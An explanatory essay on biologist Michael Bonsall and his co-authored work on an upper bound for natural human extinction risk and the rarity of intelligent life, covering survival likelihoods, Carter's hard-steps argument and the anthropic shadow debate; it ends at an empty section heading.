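# Michael Bonsall on Natural Extinction Risk and the Rarity of Intelligent Life

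## Michael Bonsall and the problem of reasoning from our own survival

Michael Bonsall is Professor of Mathematical Biology at the University of Oxford, where he leads the Mathematical Ecology Research Group. Most of his work uses mathematics to study how populations grow, compete and die out. He also co-wrote two papers that bear on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) infers from humanity's long survival that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is very small. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) infers from the dates of major steps in evolution that intelligent life is probably very rare.

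Both inferences start from the fact that we exist. Nobody can observe a history in which their own species never arose or has already died out. A record of survival might therefore look much the same to the survivors whether their odds had been good or terrible, so working out what we can learn from it takes some care.

### Career and policy work

By his own account, Bonsall did poorly at school and reached university through a foundation course. He told Whitebloom in *It's Biology's time now* that he chose Imperial College London because it offered an option in insects. Oxford's alumni site also ran a shorter version of the interview as *TIME FOR BIOLOGY* (2022). According to St Peter's College's page *Professor Michael Bonsall*, he took his first degree and doctorate at Imperial and held a Royal Society research fellowship there before he moved to Oxford.

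On the University of Oxford's page *Professor Michael Bonsall*, he says his research interests include the evolution of longevity, the effect of random noise on interacting species, and how species that share an enemy affect one another. He usually builds a theoretical model and fits it to observations from the field or the laboratory. He has also applied this approach well outside ecology, working on the likelihood of bipolar episodes and the statistics of a treatment for traumatic memories in which patients play Tetris.

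His policy work has mostly concerned genetically modified insects. From 2007 to 2016 he sat on the Advisory Committee on Releases to the Environment, which advises the British environment department, DEFRA. As part of work with the World Health Organization and an American health foundation, he helped write a guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes, which was published in June 2014. In the second half of 2015 he was science adviser to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee, which produced a report on genetically modified insects.

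The papers on extinction and intelligent life come from a different strand of the group's research. On its page *Existential Risk, Biosecurity And Biotechnology*, the Mathematical Ecology Research Group describes a collaboration with the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford's philosophy faculty. The collaborators wanted to use what is stable in ecology to limit the range of plausible catastrophes, to study past disasters such as the Black Death for clues to future ones, and to correct for the bias that comes from being a survivor. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, a doctoral student who worked in Bonsall's group, is first author of both papers. He and Bonsall wrote the 2019 paper with the philosopher Toby Ord, and the 2021 paper with Anders Sandberg and Eric Drexler, also of the Future of Humanity Institute. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall alone wrote a third paper, *Catastrophe risk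 can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (2022), about how disasters that set evolution back would change the spacing of its major steps. Because all three papers are joint work, their conclusions are best kept separate from what Bonsall has said on his own.

### Bonsall's public remarks

Bonsall told Whitebloom that human extinction is something one can "put a number on", and that the search for life on another planet is "a similar problem". He said he had considered only the fact that species either evolve or go extinct, not climate change or war. He reasoned that complex life is probably rare because evolution on Earth passed through a series of hard steps that we have seen happen only once, though a discovery elsewhere "would change the equation". When the 2022 paper came out, the University of Oxford published an announcement, *Historical catastrophes may have accelerated major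 evolutionary changes*, in which he called the rarity of life "one of the best bets" and asked whether we should not pay more attention to preserving our present home.

He is more insistent about biosecurity, meaning protection against dangerous organisms, natural or engineered. He thinks it needs far more resources and a place in the national infrastructure. "If I were going to push anything, that would be it," he told Whitebloom. He wants policies for research with both beneficial and harmful uses, and the scientific capacity to trace a new pathogen back to a bat, a bird or a laboratory.

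Bonsall wants the rules on gene editing to be proportionate to the hazard. He considers current regulation inconsistent because regulators control a single edit to a mosquito very strictly, while nothing, he says, stops someone from releasing a whole new genome into an environment. His example is the weevils that people introduced into the United States to control thistles, which have since got out of control. Bonsall works on gene-edited mosquitoes himself, so he has a stake in the rules, but he also asks for clearer responsibility for setting standards, which suggests he does not simply want less regulation. He appears to have made no public statement about risks from AI, which he mentioned to Whitebloom only as a research method.

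### Rates, likelihoods and priors

Bonsall and his co-authors estimate extinction risk using the simplest model of how rare events arrive, in which an event has the same small chance of happening every year, whatever has happened before. If the yearly rate is μ, the chance that the event has not happened after t years is e^(−μt), and the average wait is 1/μ years. At a rate of 1 in 100 per year, the average wait is a century, but only 37% of waits last that long and fewer than 1% last five centuries. The chance stays constant, so something that has lasted 500 years faces the same risk next year as it did in its first.

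In the 2019 paper the event is extinction, and μ is the natural extinction rate, the chance per year that humanity dies out from causes that do not depend on human activity. In the 2021 paper the event is an evolutionary transition, a major change in the history of life such as the origin of complex cells, and the paper estimates the average wait, β. The same exponential formula covers both, although extinction has not happened to us and the transitions have. Both papers assume a constant rate. For extinction, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues can point to fossil data on how long species last, which fit this assumption well. For transitions, the 2021 paper concedes that it is crude and defends it as the choice that needs the fewest biological assumptions.

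Suppose a dam has stood for 500 years. Either it is badly built and has a 1 in 100 chance of failing each year, or it is well built and has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The probability that it would still be standing is 0.0067 if it is badly built and 0.95 if it is well built. These are the likelihoods of the two hypotheses. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The relative likelihood of the bad-dam hypothesis is the ratio of the two, about 1 to 140.

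To turn that ratio into the probability that the dam is bad, one also needs a prior, which is the probability one gave that hypothesis before looking at the evidence. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior, or the probability after looking, is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. Someone who began with even odds should now put the chance of a bad dam at 0.7%, while someone who knew beforehand that 99 in 100 dams of this type were bad should still put it at 41%. In the 2019 paper, Bonsall and his coauthors report relative likelihoods and leave the prior to the reader. In the 2021 paper, he and his coauthors choose a prior and calculate posteriors, so their answer depends on that choice.

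A long record of survival can also be strong evidence against high extinction rates, but never against low ones, because the likelihood e^(−μt) is greatest when the rate μ is zero and falls steadily as μ rises. The 2019 result is therefore an upper bound, not an estimate.

### Observation selection effects

So far, anyone could have inspected the dam. Suppose instead that the only person who will ever inspect it lives in the valley below and would drown if it failed. Whenever that person checks, they will find the dam standing. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only histories that produce observers can be observed.

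The astrophysicist Brandon Carter set out the logic for biologists. Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, begins with a barn that is losing wheat to either mice or rats. The farmer sets a trap and catches a mouse. This looks like evidence for mice, until one learns that the trap is a mousetrap and could hardly have caught a rat. A mouse was the likely catch on either theory, so the catch does not discriminate between them. Carter's rule is to replace the probability of the evidence on the bare theory with its probability given all the conditions under which the observation took place. Those conditions include the limits of the instruments and also, which is the point of the anthropic principle, the fact that the observers are living organisms. (Carter came to think "self-selection principle" would have been a better name, since the rule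 applies to any observers, human or not.)

By this rule, the presence of life on Earth does not show that life is common on habitable planets, though people often argue that it does. The first planet that any observers examine is bound to be their own, which must have life on it however rare life is. Carter credits Francis Crick with the same point. A second inhabited planet would be real evidence that life is common if it were chosen without regard to whether it had life. This is what Bonsall meant by a discovery that would change the equation.

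### Carter's coincidence

Carter thought our own case could teach us something about how rare we are, because we know when we appeared as well as that we appeared. Evolution took about 4 billion years to produce a scientific civilisation on Earth, and the Sun can burn hydrogen steadily for about 10 billion years. These figures agree to within a factor of two or so. We would not expect them to, because stars burn slowly due to the weakness of gravity, while evolution is slow due to the complexity of living systems.

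Carter compares the Sun's lifetime with the average time intelligence would take to evolve if nothing cut the process short. There are three possibilities.

If intelligence normally takes far less time to evolve than a star lasts, it should have appeared early in the Sun's life. It did not, and Carter could think of no particular reason for a long delay.

If intelligence normally takes about as long to evolve as a star lasts, the match would be a coincidence, because the two times are unrelated and nobody knows the average time for intelligence to within many orders of magnitude. Carter therefore sets this possibility aside unless the evidence excludes the other two.

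If observers normally take far longer to evolve than a star lasts, most planets never produce any. On the few that do, evolution must have been unusually fast, but it need only have been fast enough to finish before the star burned out. Suppose evolution depends on one improbable event with an average wait of a thousand stellar lifetimes. On the planets where the event happens in time, it is almost equally likely to happen at any point in the star's life, so it falls in the first hundredth on only about one in a hundred of them. Observers on such planets should expect to find themselves well into their star's life, as we do. Carter therefore chose this case and accepted its corollary that civilisations like ours are "exceedingly rare".

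Carter then asked how many improbable events there were. Let n be the number of "critical steps" (many later writers call them hard steps), each with an average wait longer than the star's lifetime. The chance of completing all of them by time t grows roughly as t^n, so the more steps there are, the later the last one tends to fall. On average it leaves a fraction 1/(n + 1) of the available time unused: half for one step, a third for two, an eleventh for ten. Since the Sun has about half its life left, Carter concluded that there were only one or two critical steps, perhaps the origin of the genetic code and the final breakthrough in brain development. This surprised him because he had expected a large number.

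He noted that Earth might become uninhabitable long before the Sun dies, which would allow for more steps. Later climate models support this. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give complex life another 0.8 to 1.3 billion years. This shorter habitable period may also explain why Bonsall told Whitebloom that we are four fifths of the way through the Sun's lifetime, a figure that is wrong for the Sun but about right for Earth's habitable period.

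Carter admitted that the argument could not be "absolutely watertight". It depends on two judgements. The first is that a match between the timescales would be a coincidence, which is reasonable only if we really don't know how long intelligence should take to evolve. The second is that nothing delayed evolution. If oxygen took billions of years to build up in the air of every Earth-like planet, for example, intelligence could evolve late and still be common. In the 2021 paper, Bonsall and his co-authors turn the first judgement into an explicit prior and test the second with a model in which oxygen comes late.

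### The anthropic shadow

Carter's argument concerns events that had to happen for us to exist, but selection effects also apply to events that had to *not* happen. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, point out that we could never discover that an asteroid 100 kilometres across had struck Earth within the last million years, because the impact would have prevented our existence. They argue that the absence of such a crater is therefore no evidence that such impacts are rare. They call this region of severe, recent and unobservable catastrophes the anthropic shadow. Ćirković (2007) had already noted, in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, that we can expect a large catastrophe tomorrow but cannot expect to find traces of one that happened yesterday.

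Ćirković and colleagues illustrate the effect with a toy model. Suppose that a giant volcanic eruption had a probability P of 0.5 in some past period, and that humans would survive it with probability Q of 0.1. Imagine 1,000 copies of Earth. On 500 there is no eruption, and humans survive. The other 500 have an eruption, and humans survive on 50 of them. Of the 550 Earths that still have observers, only 50, or 9%, had an eruption. The true probability was 50%, which is 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so they conclude that we should have "no confidence" in historical estimates for events that would certainly have killed everyone.

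The bias is supposed to affect hazards that could have destroyed our ancestors and whose frequency we know mainly from Earth's record. Other kinds of evidence can avoid it. For instance, astronomers who count asteroids through telescopes do not depend on the record of past impacts.

If the conclusion were right, it would undermine any attempt to bound the extinction rate from survival. But the argument has a gap, because the toy model takes P as known and calculates what survivors will find in their past, whereas a scientist knows the past and has to estimate P. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the shadow makes essentially no difference to that estimate. The record of survivors does tend to show fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, which is a reason to raise the estimate. But their survival is itself evidence that the rate is low, and the two effects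 cancel.

Over n periods, the probability of seeing exactly k eruptions and surviving them all is proportional to P^k (1 − P)^(n−k) Q^k. The last factor, Q^k, is the same whatever P is, so it does not affect which value of P is most likely. The rest is the formula for tossing a biased coin, which peaks where P equals the observed frequency, k/n. Ćirković and colleagues give an expression of the same form when they extend their model to several disasters. Even when every eruption is fatal, a long run without one is good evidence that eruptions are rare.

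Thomas has an example similar to the mousetrap, in which someone fishes with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only large fish. Ordinarily this is no evidence about small fish. But if we learn that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is itself evidence that there are no small fish. Thomas thinks the fact that we are here this late is informative in the same way, and that we should not treat our survival merely as a condition of our being able to observe anything.

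I find it hard to see what is wrong with this as an account of the toy model.

 

The harder question is when to treat our survival as evidence and when as a precondition for observing anything. Bonsall and his co-authors take the cautious approach in both papers, dividing the likelihood by the probability that observers would arise at all. In the 2019 paper this correction can only loosen the bound, so it tests how robust the result is, and if Thomas is right, the uncorrected figures are still valid. The correction matters much more in the 2021 paper. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that without it, the same fossil dates would almost guarantee that every transition happens within 100 billion years, and the case for extreme rarity would largely disappear.

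## The upper bound on natural human extinction

In the 2019 paper, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use how long humanity has lasted to estimate an upper bound on the chance that nature will wipe us out. Our ancestors lived with every natural hazard of their time, including any that scientists have yet to identify, so the bound covers all of them together. Another method is to list the hazards, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, and add up their probabilities, but nobody could be sure that the list was complete, and the chance that any one hazard would kill everybody is very uncertain.

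### From survival time to a yearly rate

If the natural extinction rate μ is constant, humanity survives t years with probability e^(−μt). Anatomically modern human fossils from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, and the paper's most cautious calculation uses t = 200,000. Survival for that long would have been a 1 in 10 event if e^(−μt) = 0.1, which gives μ = 2.30/t, or about 1 in 87,000 per year. For survival to have been a one-in-a-million event, μ must equal 13.8/t, or about 1 in 14,000 per year. Strictly, the 1 in 10 and one-in-a-million figures are likelihoods relative to a reference rate of 1 in 100 million per year, but survival at that rate was 99.8% probable, so the comparison hardly changes the results.

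Both bounds are inversely proportional to t, so doubling the length of the record halves them. Fossils from Morocco move the start of the record back to about 315,000 years ago, although their braincases may be more primitive. One can also start the record at the split with the Neanderthals or at the origin of the genus *Homo*.

| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly rate with relative likelihood 1 in 10 | Yearly rate with relative likelihood 1 in a million |
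|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern human fossils, Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Over a century, a rate of 1 in 14,000 per year comes to a risk of about 0.7%. A rate of 1 in 87,000 comes to 0.11%, and 1 in 870,000 to 0.011%.

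The true rate has a 10% chance of exceeding the figure in the 1 in 10 column only under a uniform prior, which gives equal probability to equally wide ranges of μ. Such a prior favours high rates, because it puts ten times as much probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 as between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. A log-uniform prior gives those two ranges the same probability. If it starts at 1 in 100 million, the chance that μ exceeds 1 in 87,000 is about 0.6%.

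No one has to accept either prior, but a person would have to start out a million times as confident in the higher rate of 1 in 14,000 as in the reference rate to end up considering them equally likely.

### Whether the past rate applies to us

The formula also works for a rate that has changed, provided μ is the average over the whole period. A long record is thus poor evidence about a recent rise. If the yearly risk had jumped a thousand years ago to 1 in 1,000, we would still have had a 37% chance of surviving to the present. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore apply the bound only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen.

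Most natural risks of extinction have probably fallen, because there are far more of us, we live in many more habitats and we have better technology. Modern conditions could make a few of them worse, and the bound does not cover that increase. Baum (2023), however, argues in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* that deep human history provides little insight into the present risk of global catastrophe from natural hazards. Part of this disagreement is about scope, because Baum includes the collapse of civilisation. The survival of people who had no civilisation to lose is weak evidence about that risk, but better evidence about extinction.

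The two-million-year figure also assumes that earlier members of *Homo* faced the same risk as we do, which is harder to accept. A genus survives as long as any of its species does, and several human species died out while *Homo* survived. An unbroken line of descent is also a bad measure of a species' risk. Every living species has ancestors going back almost four billion years, and using that number in the formula would give a bound of about 1 in 1.7 billion per year, far below the rate at which mammal species disappear. The bounds based on *Homo sapiens* alone avoid this problem, so 1 in 87,000 is much safer to rely on than 1 in 870,000.

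### Survivorship and the four models

The main objection to the bound is that a species may need a long time to produce anyone who can date fossils. If so, anyone who examines the fossil record will find that their species has survived a long time, even if the extinction rate is high. This is the observation selection effect described in the previous section, applied to our own species.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the word "observerhood" for the ability to collect and analyse data on one's own survival. They replace e^(−μt) with the probability of surviving t years given that the species lasts long enough to reach observerhood. The result depends on how observerhood arises, so they try four models. In the first, it arises by chance in a single step with a constant yearly rate θ, as it might if language came from one mutation. In the second, the rate rises over time, perhaps because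 populations grow. In the third, observerhood requires several chance steps in sequence. In the fourth, it takes a fixed τ years.

When observerhood comes quickly, the correction disappears in every model. In the single-step model the corrected likelihood is

e^(−μt) × [1 + (μ/θ)(1 − e^(−θt))].

As θ approaches zero, meaning that observers would normally take far longer than 200,000 years to appear, this becomes (1 + μt)e^(−μt). The 1 in 10 bound then loosens from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 51,000, and the one-in-a-million bound from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. Both bounds change by less than a factor of two, even if observers take billions of years to appear on average.

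The correction is this small because species with high extinction rates rarely survive long enough to have a long record. Suppose a species typically lasts 1,000 years, while observerhood takes a million years on average. Almost all such species die out first. The few that reach observerhood do so after about 1,000 years, because those that needed longer nearly always died out before reaching it. Their scientists would find a survival record about 1,000 years long, and ours is 200 times as long. In effect, a species with observers has survived one wait of average length 1/μ before they appeared and can expect another afterwards. The sum of two such waits exceeds t with probability (1 + μt)e^(−μt).

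Each additional step adds another wait, so the bias grows. By the same reasoning, three very slow steps would loosen the two bounds to about 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 9,400. The bias becomes severe only when early observers are almost impossible. In the rising-rate model, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that the chance of having reached observerhood would have to grow roughly as the 14th power of time for a 200,000-year record to be typical at an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000. Even among survivors, the chance of observers would then be less than one in a trillion within the first 10,000 years and about 1% within 100,000 years.

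The fixed-time model is the extreme case. Its likelihood is e^(−μ(t−τ)), so only the years after observerhood begins at τ count as evidence. If τ is 100,000 years, both bounds double. If τ is 190,000 years, only 10,000 years of evidence remain, and the bound at 1 in 10 likelihood rises to about 1 in 4,300 per year. If τ is the full 200,000 years, there is no bound.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject this model because virtually every biological and cultural process involves some chance. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, the probability of surviving a fixed 200,000 years is e^(−20), or about 1 in 485 million (they print 1 in 200 million). Anyone who explains our record by luck on that scale should also consider species that were lucky enough to produce observers within their first 10,000 years. Unless producing observers that early is even less likely than surviving 200,000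 years, early observers will outnumber late ones, and a record as long as ours would be very surprising. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider it exceptionally overconfident to assign early observers such a low probability.

This is a good argument, and it works even for someone who thinks the fixed-time model is probably true. Suppose we are 99% sure that observers take exactly 200,000 years to appear, and we assign the remaining 1% to a model in which they appear after a single chance step with an average wait of a million years. At an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 per year, more than 99% of the chance that observers ever appear still comes from the single-step model, and those observers would usually appear early. The 1 in 10 bound loosens to about 1 in 18,500 per year, roughly five times weaker.

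Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' archaeological evidence is less convincing. Symbolic art, geometric blades and ornaments became widespread in Europe and Western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but archaeologists have found artwork and advanced tools up to 164,000 years old in parts of Africa. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues infer that humanity could have developed much earlier than it did. The dates do show that one stage of development did not have to happen at a fixed time. But people who make art are still far from being able to date fossils, and the communities that had art first did not go on to develop science 100,000 years before everyone else.

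### Whether the correction is needed

Thomas thinks the correction fails for the same reason as the anthropic shadow in the volcano model: it treats the appearance of observers as given, even though their appearance is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. The probability that humanity survives t years and observers appear within that time is F(t)e^(−μt), where F(t) is the chance that a species which survives t years produces observers in that time. Since F(t) does not depend on the extinction rate μ, it cancels when we compare rates. The original bounds are therefore unchanged, even in the fixed-time model.

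Thomas imagines a Martian who studies human history. Her existence does not depend on our survival, so she can use e^(−μt) without correction. A human with the same data differs from her only in knowing that he is the human, and Thomas sees no reason why that should affect his estimate of the extinction rate. The argument relies on the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle, the rule that we should usually match our confidence in an event to its known chance. In *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, Thomas (2021) had already developed a version of this rule for reasoning about our own existence.

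One could object that our existence can never be evidence, since we could not have observed the alternative. Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, answers this with a game of Russian roulette. A player picks at random between two guns, one of which fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000, then pulls the trigger and survives. If survival is no evidence about which gun it was, the player should be willing to switch guns for a second round. But players who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while those who switch survive both about once in 1,000 times. Jonas Moss disputed Crisford's argument in a comment but later withdrew the objection.

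The result also holds under the two best-known rules for reasoning about one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were a random member of all the observers in our world, while under the self-indication assumption, our existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Taylor (2023), in *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, applies both to a Cold War survivor who wonders whether the risk of extinction was 99% or 10%. If the two risk levels were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the risk was 99% falls to about 1.1% under both rules. An ordinary calculation that counts survival as evidence gives the same answer.

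Crisford did find one way to defend the anthropic shadow, but it requires many inhabited planets and a peculiar reference class, the group of observers from which we regard ourselves as a random draw. The class must contain only observers at the same point in their planet's history as we are in ours. With a broader class, the effect is slight. In an online discussion of Thomas's paper, Lukas Finnveden considered a case where the risk per period is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 10. After one period of survival, the chance of the higher risk under the self-sampling assumption is 35.7% if there is one planet and 38.5% if there are two. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, argue more generally that the choice of class makes no substantive difference if the class is large enough, which leaves little support for such a narrow one.

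Turchin (2022) still defends the anthropic shadow in *A Pin and a Balloon*, and thinks it could shorten Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100, which would still leave at least millions of years. This factor applies to the whole planet's habitability, so it does not carry over directly to the bound on human extinction. Thomas's argument is stronger, and the dispute has limited importance for the bound because the correction is large only when early observers are close to impossible.

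Vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space, would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, leaving neither fossils nor survivors. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) bounded the rate of such events without relying on our survival. They used Earth's formation date, since frequent catastrophes would make observers more likely to live on planets that formed early. According to Thomas, their method gives an average wait of at least 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence, while the plain survival formula gives 4.5 billion. Either figure makes vacuum decay far too rare to affect the bound on human extinction.

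### Checks against other evidence

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also compare the bound with extinction rates for mammals. This evidence depends much less on our own survival, because most other mammals could have died out without preventing anyone from studying fossils. The highest estimate they cite, a median from the fossil record, is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 per species per year. Another fossil estimate is 0.4 per million, and methods based on DNA give 0.2 to 0.4 for primates and as little as 0.02 for mammals generally, though other researchers have criticised these methods. All these rates are well below 1 in 87,000, but the highest is above the 1 in 870,000 bound from the genus *Homo*, which is another reason to treat that bound with caution.

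The lifespans of our closest relatives are also consistent with this bound. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. Hominins, the group that includes humans and our extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees, have a median species lifespan of about 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the record. If extinction comes at a constant rate, these medians imply a yearly risk between about 1 in 900,000 and 1 in 1.4 million. Some of those species probably died out because of us, so the natural rate may have been lower.

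Mass extinctions are much rarer. There have been five major ones in the past 541 million years, and counting 13 lesser ones brings the frequency to about one every 30 million years. This is a weak test, because many species die out between mass extinctions for local reasons, such as competition or gradual environmental change.

The frequencies of particular disasters are a more direct check on the bound. Asteroids at least 1 kilometre across strike about once every 500,000 years, and those of 5 kilometres or more about once every 6 million. The paper's estimated intervals between dangerous stellar explosions are 100 million years or more. An older estimate puts eruptions of over 1,000 cubic kilometres 1.1 million years apart, but a 2018 estimate puts them only 17,000 years apart. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe the 2018 rate as exceeding their most conservative bound, but 1 in 17,000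 is slightly below that bound of 1 in 14,000. It is about five times the 1 in 87,000 bound.

Such eruptions can occur every 17,000 years without contradicting the 1 in 87,000 bound, as long as they don't usually kill everyone. At that rate, about a dozen have occurred since *Homo sapiens* appeared, and we survived them all. Together, the rate and the bound imply that at most about one in five would cause our extinction. The eruptions geologists have linked to mass extinctions are flood basalts, which are far larger and occur only every 20 to 30 million years.

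Someone who believes in the anthropic shadow could reply that we survived those dozen eruptions by luck. The best test is Toba in Sumatra, the most severe eruption of the past two million years, about 74,000 years ago. Ćirković mentions a speculative hypothesis that it reduced humanity to about 1,000 people. But some African climate records show no severe volcanic winter, and people in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption. These records could still miss a short disaster followed by a quick recovery. The other great apes provide stronger evidence, because we could have survived without them. If Toba had nearly killed us, their populations should have crashed too, but genetic studies find no crash around that time in most of them, with the possible exceptions of eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans.

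## The argument that intelligent life is rare

Carter used a single date, the late arrival of intelligence, to estimate how many hard steps there were. In the 2021 paper, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead fix the number of steps and use the dates of several to estimate how hard each one was.

### The model

They consider four transitions: the origin of life, the origin of eukaryotes (the complex cells that make up animals, plants and fungi), the origin of sex, and the origin of human language and intelligence. Our evolution required all four, and biologists still disagree about how likely each one was. They leave out multicellular life because it evolved independently more than 40 times, so it cannot be very difficult to evolve.

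The transitions happen in order. Once one is complete, the next has a constant chance of happening each year, with an average wait of β. In the paper's main set of dates, Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago, life began 3.8 billion years ago, eukaryotes appeared 1.8 billion years ago, sexual reproduction began 1.2 billion years ago, and intelligence appeared roughly now. Earth can support complex life for about another billion years, so the whole habitable period is 5.2 billion years.

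To correct for observation selection, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues divide the likelihood of the dates by the probability that all the steps happen within the habitable period. The effect is easiest to see with a single step. If intelligence needed only one transition, which came 4.2 billion years into the 5.2 billion available, the corrected likelihood is

(1/β)e^(−4.2/β) ÷ (1 − e^(−5.2/β)),

with β in billions of years. The likelihoods below are probability densities per billion years.

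| Average wait β (billions of years) | Chance of happening in time | Uncorrected likelihood | Corrected likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 100% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1 | 99% | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 5.2 | 63% | 0.086 | 0.14 |
| 52 | 10% | 0.018 | 0.19 |
| 5,200 | 0.1% | 0.0002 | 0.19 |

If the average wait were 100 million years, intelligence would almost certainly have appeared in the first billion years, so our late date practically rules this out. For very long average waits, the corrected likelihood levels off at 1/5.2, or 0.19, because the date is equally likely to fall anywhere in the 5.2-billion-year habitable period, as in Carter's case of a single improbable event. We therefore cannot use our date to distinguish an average wait of 52 billion years from one of 5,200 billion. Similarly, for n very slow steps in a habitable period L, the corrected likelihood approaches n!/Lⁿ,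 which is never zero.

### The results

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give β a log-uniform prior from about five minutes, roughly how long fast bacteria take to divide, to 10 billion billion years. They then calculate how probable it is that the rates give a planet like Earth more than a certain chance of producing intelligence in time.

| Steps in the model | More than 1%: before and after the dates | More than 1 in 10¹²: before and after | More than 1 in 10²⁴: before and after |
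|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42%, 2.6% | 66%, 25% | 94%, 68% |
| Life, eukaryotes, intelligence | 27%, 0.2% | 51%, 6% | 84%, 30% |
| All four | 18%, 0.03% | 39%, 1.4% | 71%, 11% |

In the three-step model, the probability that the rates give intelligence more than a 1% chance of arising falls from 27% in the prior to only 0.2% in the posterior. There is about a 70% probability that they give it less than 1 chance in 10²⁴, which is so low that we could well be alone in the observable universe.

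The drop is so large because the prior gave each step about a 61% chance of having an average wait shorter than Earth's habitable period, and most of that probability was on waits far shorter than those observed. The dates rule out nearly all of these fast rates but not the slow ones. The result also depends heavily on the number of steps. With the same prior, a model with only the single step in the first table would leave 23% of the probability on rates that give intelligence more than a 1% chance, a hundred times as much as the three-step model.

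These figures treat the dates as exact, which makes the result look firmer than it is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this in a model with only two steps, the origin of life and the emergence of eukaryotes. The share above 1% is 4% with exact dates, but 16% when the origin of life can take between zero and 900 million years and eukaryotes between 0.8 and 2.8 billion years. Life might then be common, though they still expect intelligence to be rare.

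### How far the prior decides

The upper limit of the prior is arbitrary, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge, and dating evidence cannot correct it. In the single-step example, raising the limit from 10¹⁰ to 10²⁰ billion years would cut the 23% to 11% without any new evidence about evolution.

They therefore ask how low the limit would have to be to change their conclusion. In the three-step model, it would have to be about 40 billion years per step for there to be a 10% probability that the rates give intelligence a better than 10% chance of arising. For that probability to reach 50%, the limit would have to be about 6 billion years, barely longer than Earth's habitable period. They consider such limits unrealistically low.

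This is a reasonable defence of the claim that intelligence is unlikely on any one planet, but it doesn't show that we are alone. Even if each of the three steps took 40 billion years on average, intelligence would arise in time on about 1 planet in 3,000. It would still be common in a galaxy with hundreds of billions of stars, if a fair number of them have suitable planets. To bring the chance down to one in a trillion, each step would have to take nearly 30 trillion years on average. So the case for our being alone depends on taking seriously waits thousands of times longer than Earth's habitable period.

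Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use combinatorics to argue that such long waits are possible. If a transition needs N independent yes-or-no conditions to be met at once, its rate falls as 2^(−N), so a few dozen extra conditions can make it billions of times slower. Their example is a protein with 300 units, which could fold into more than 10²⁸⁵ shapes. A random search would never find the right one, yet most real proteins fold within seconds because evolution has favoured those that fold reliably. Before life began there was no evolution to help, so the first steps may have depended on something closer to a random search. The example shows why extremely long waits are possible, but also that simply counting combinations can greatly overstate the wait when some process guides the search.

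### What would change the conclusion

A second, independent origin of life would be the strongest evidence against a very slow transition, and would count far more than the date of a single origin. Given about 4 billion years, life would have a 63% chance of beginning again on Earth if the average wait were 4 billion years, but only a 0.1% chance if it were 4,000 billion. Life on Mars would count only if it had begun separately, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues expect any Martian life to share an ancestor with ours.

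Earlier dates would help much less. Even eukaryotes from 3 billion years ago would not rule out an average wait of more than 1,000 billion years. They calculate that evidence of life within 5 million years of Earth becoming habitable would be enough to show that the origin of life is not extremely rare. Discovering an easy route to life in the laboratory would also count against their argument. They predict that some puzzles, such as how cells evolved error correction before they had any, will turn out to be explainable only by an extremely unlikely event.

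The conclusion also depends on how long Earth will stay habitable. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, calculate that land plants could survive for another 1.6 to 1.86 billion years, rather than about 1 billion, if rock weathering depends only weakly on temperature. Carter's rule for the average time left over would then give a best estimate of two or three hard steps instead of about four. Hard steps would still be needed, because we would still have arrived more than two thirds of the way through the habitable period.

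### Whether our existence is evidence

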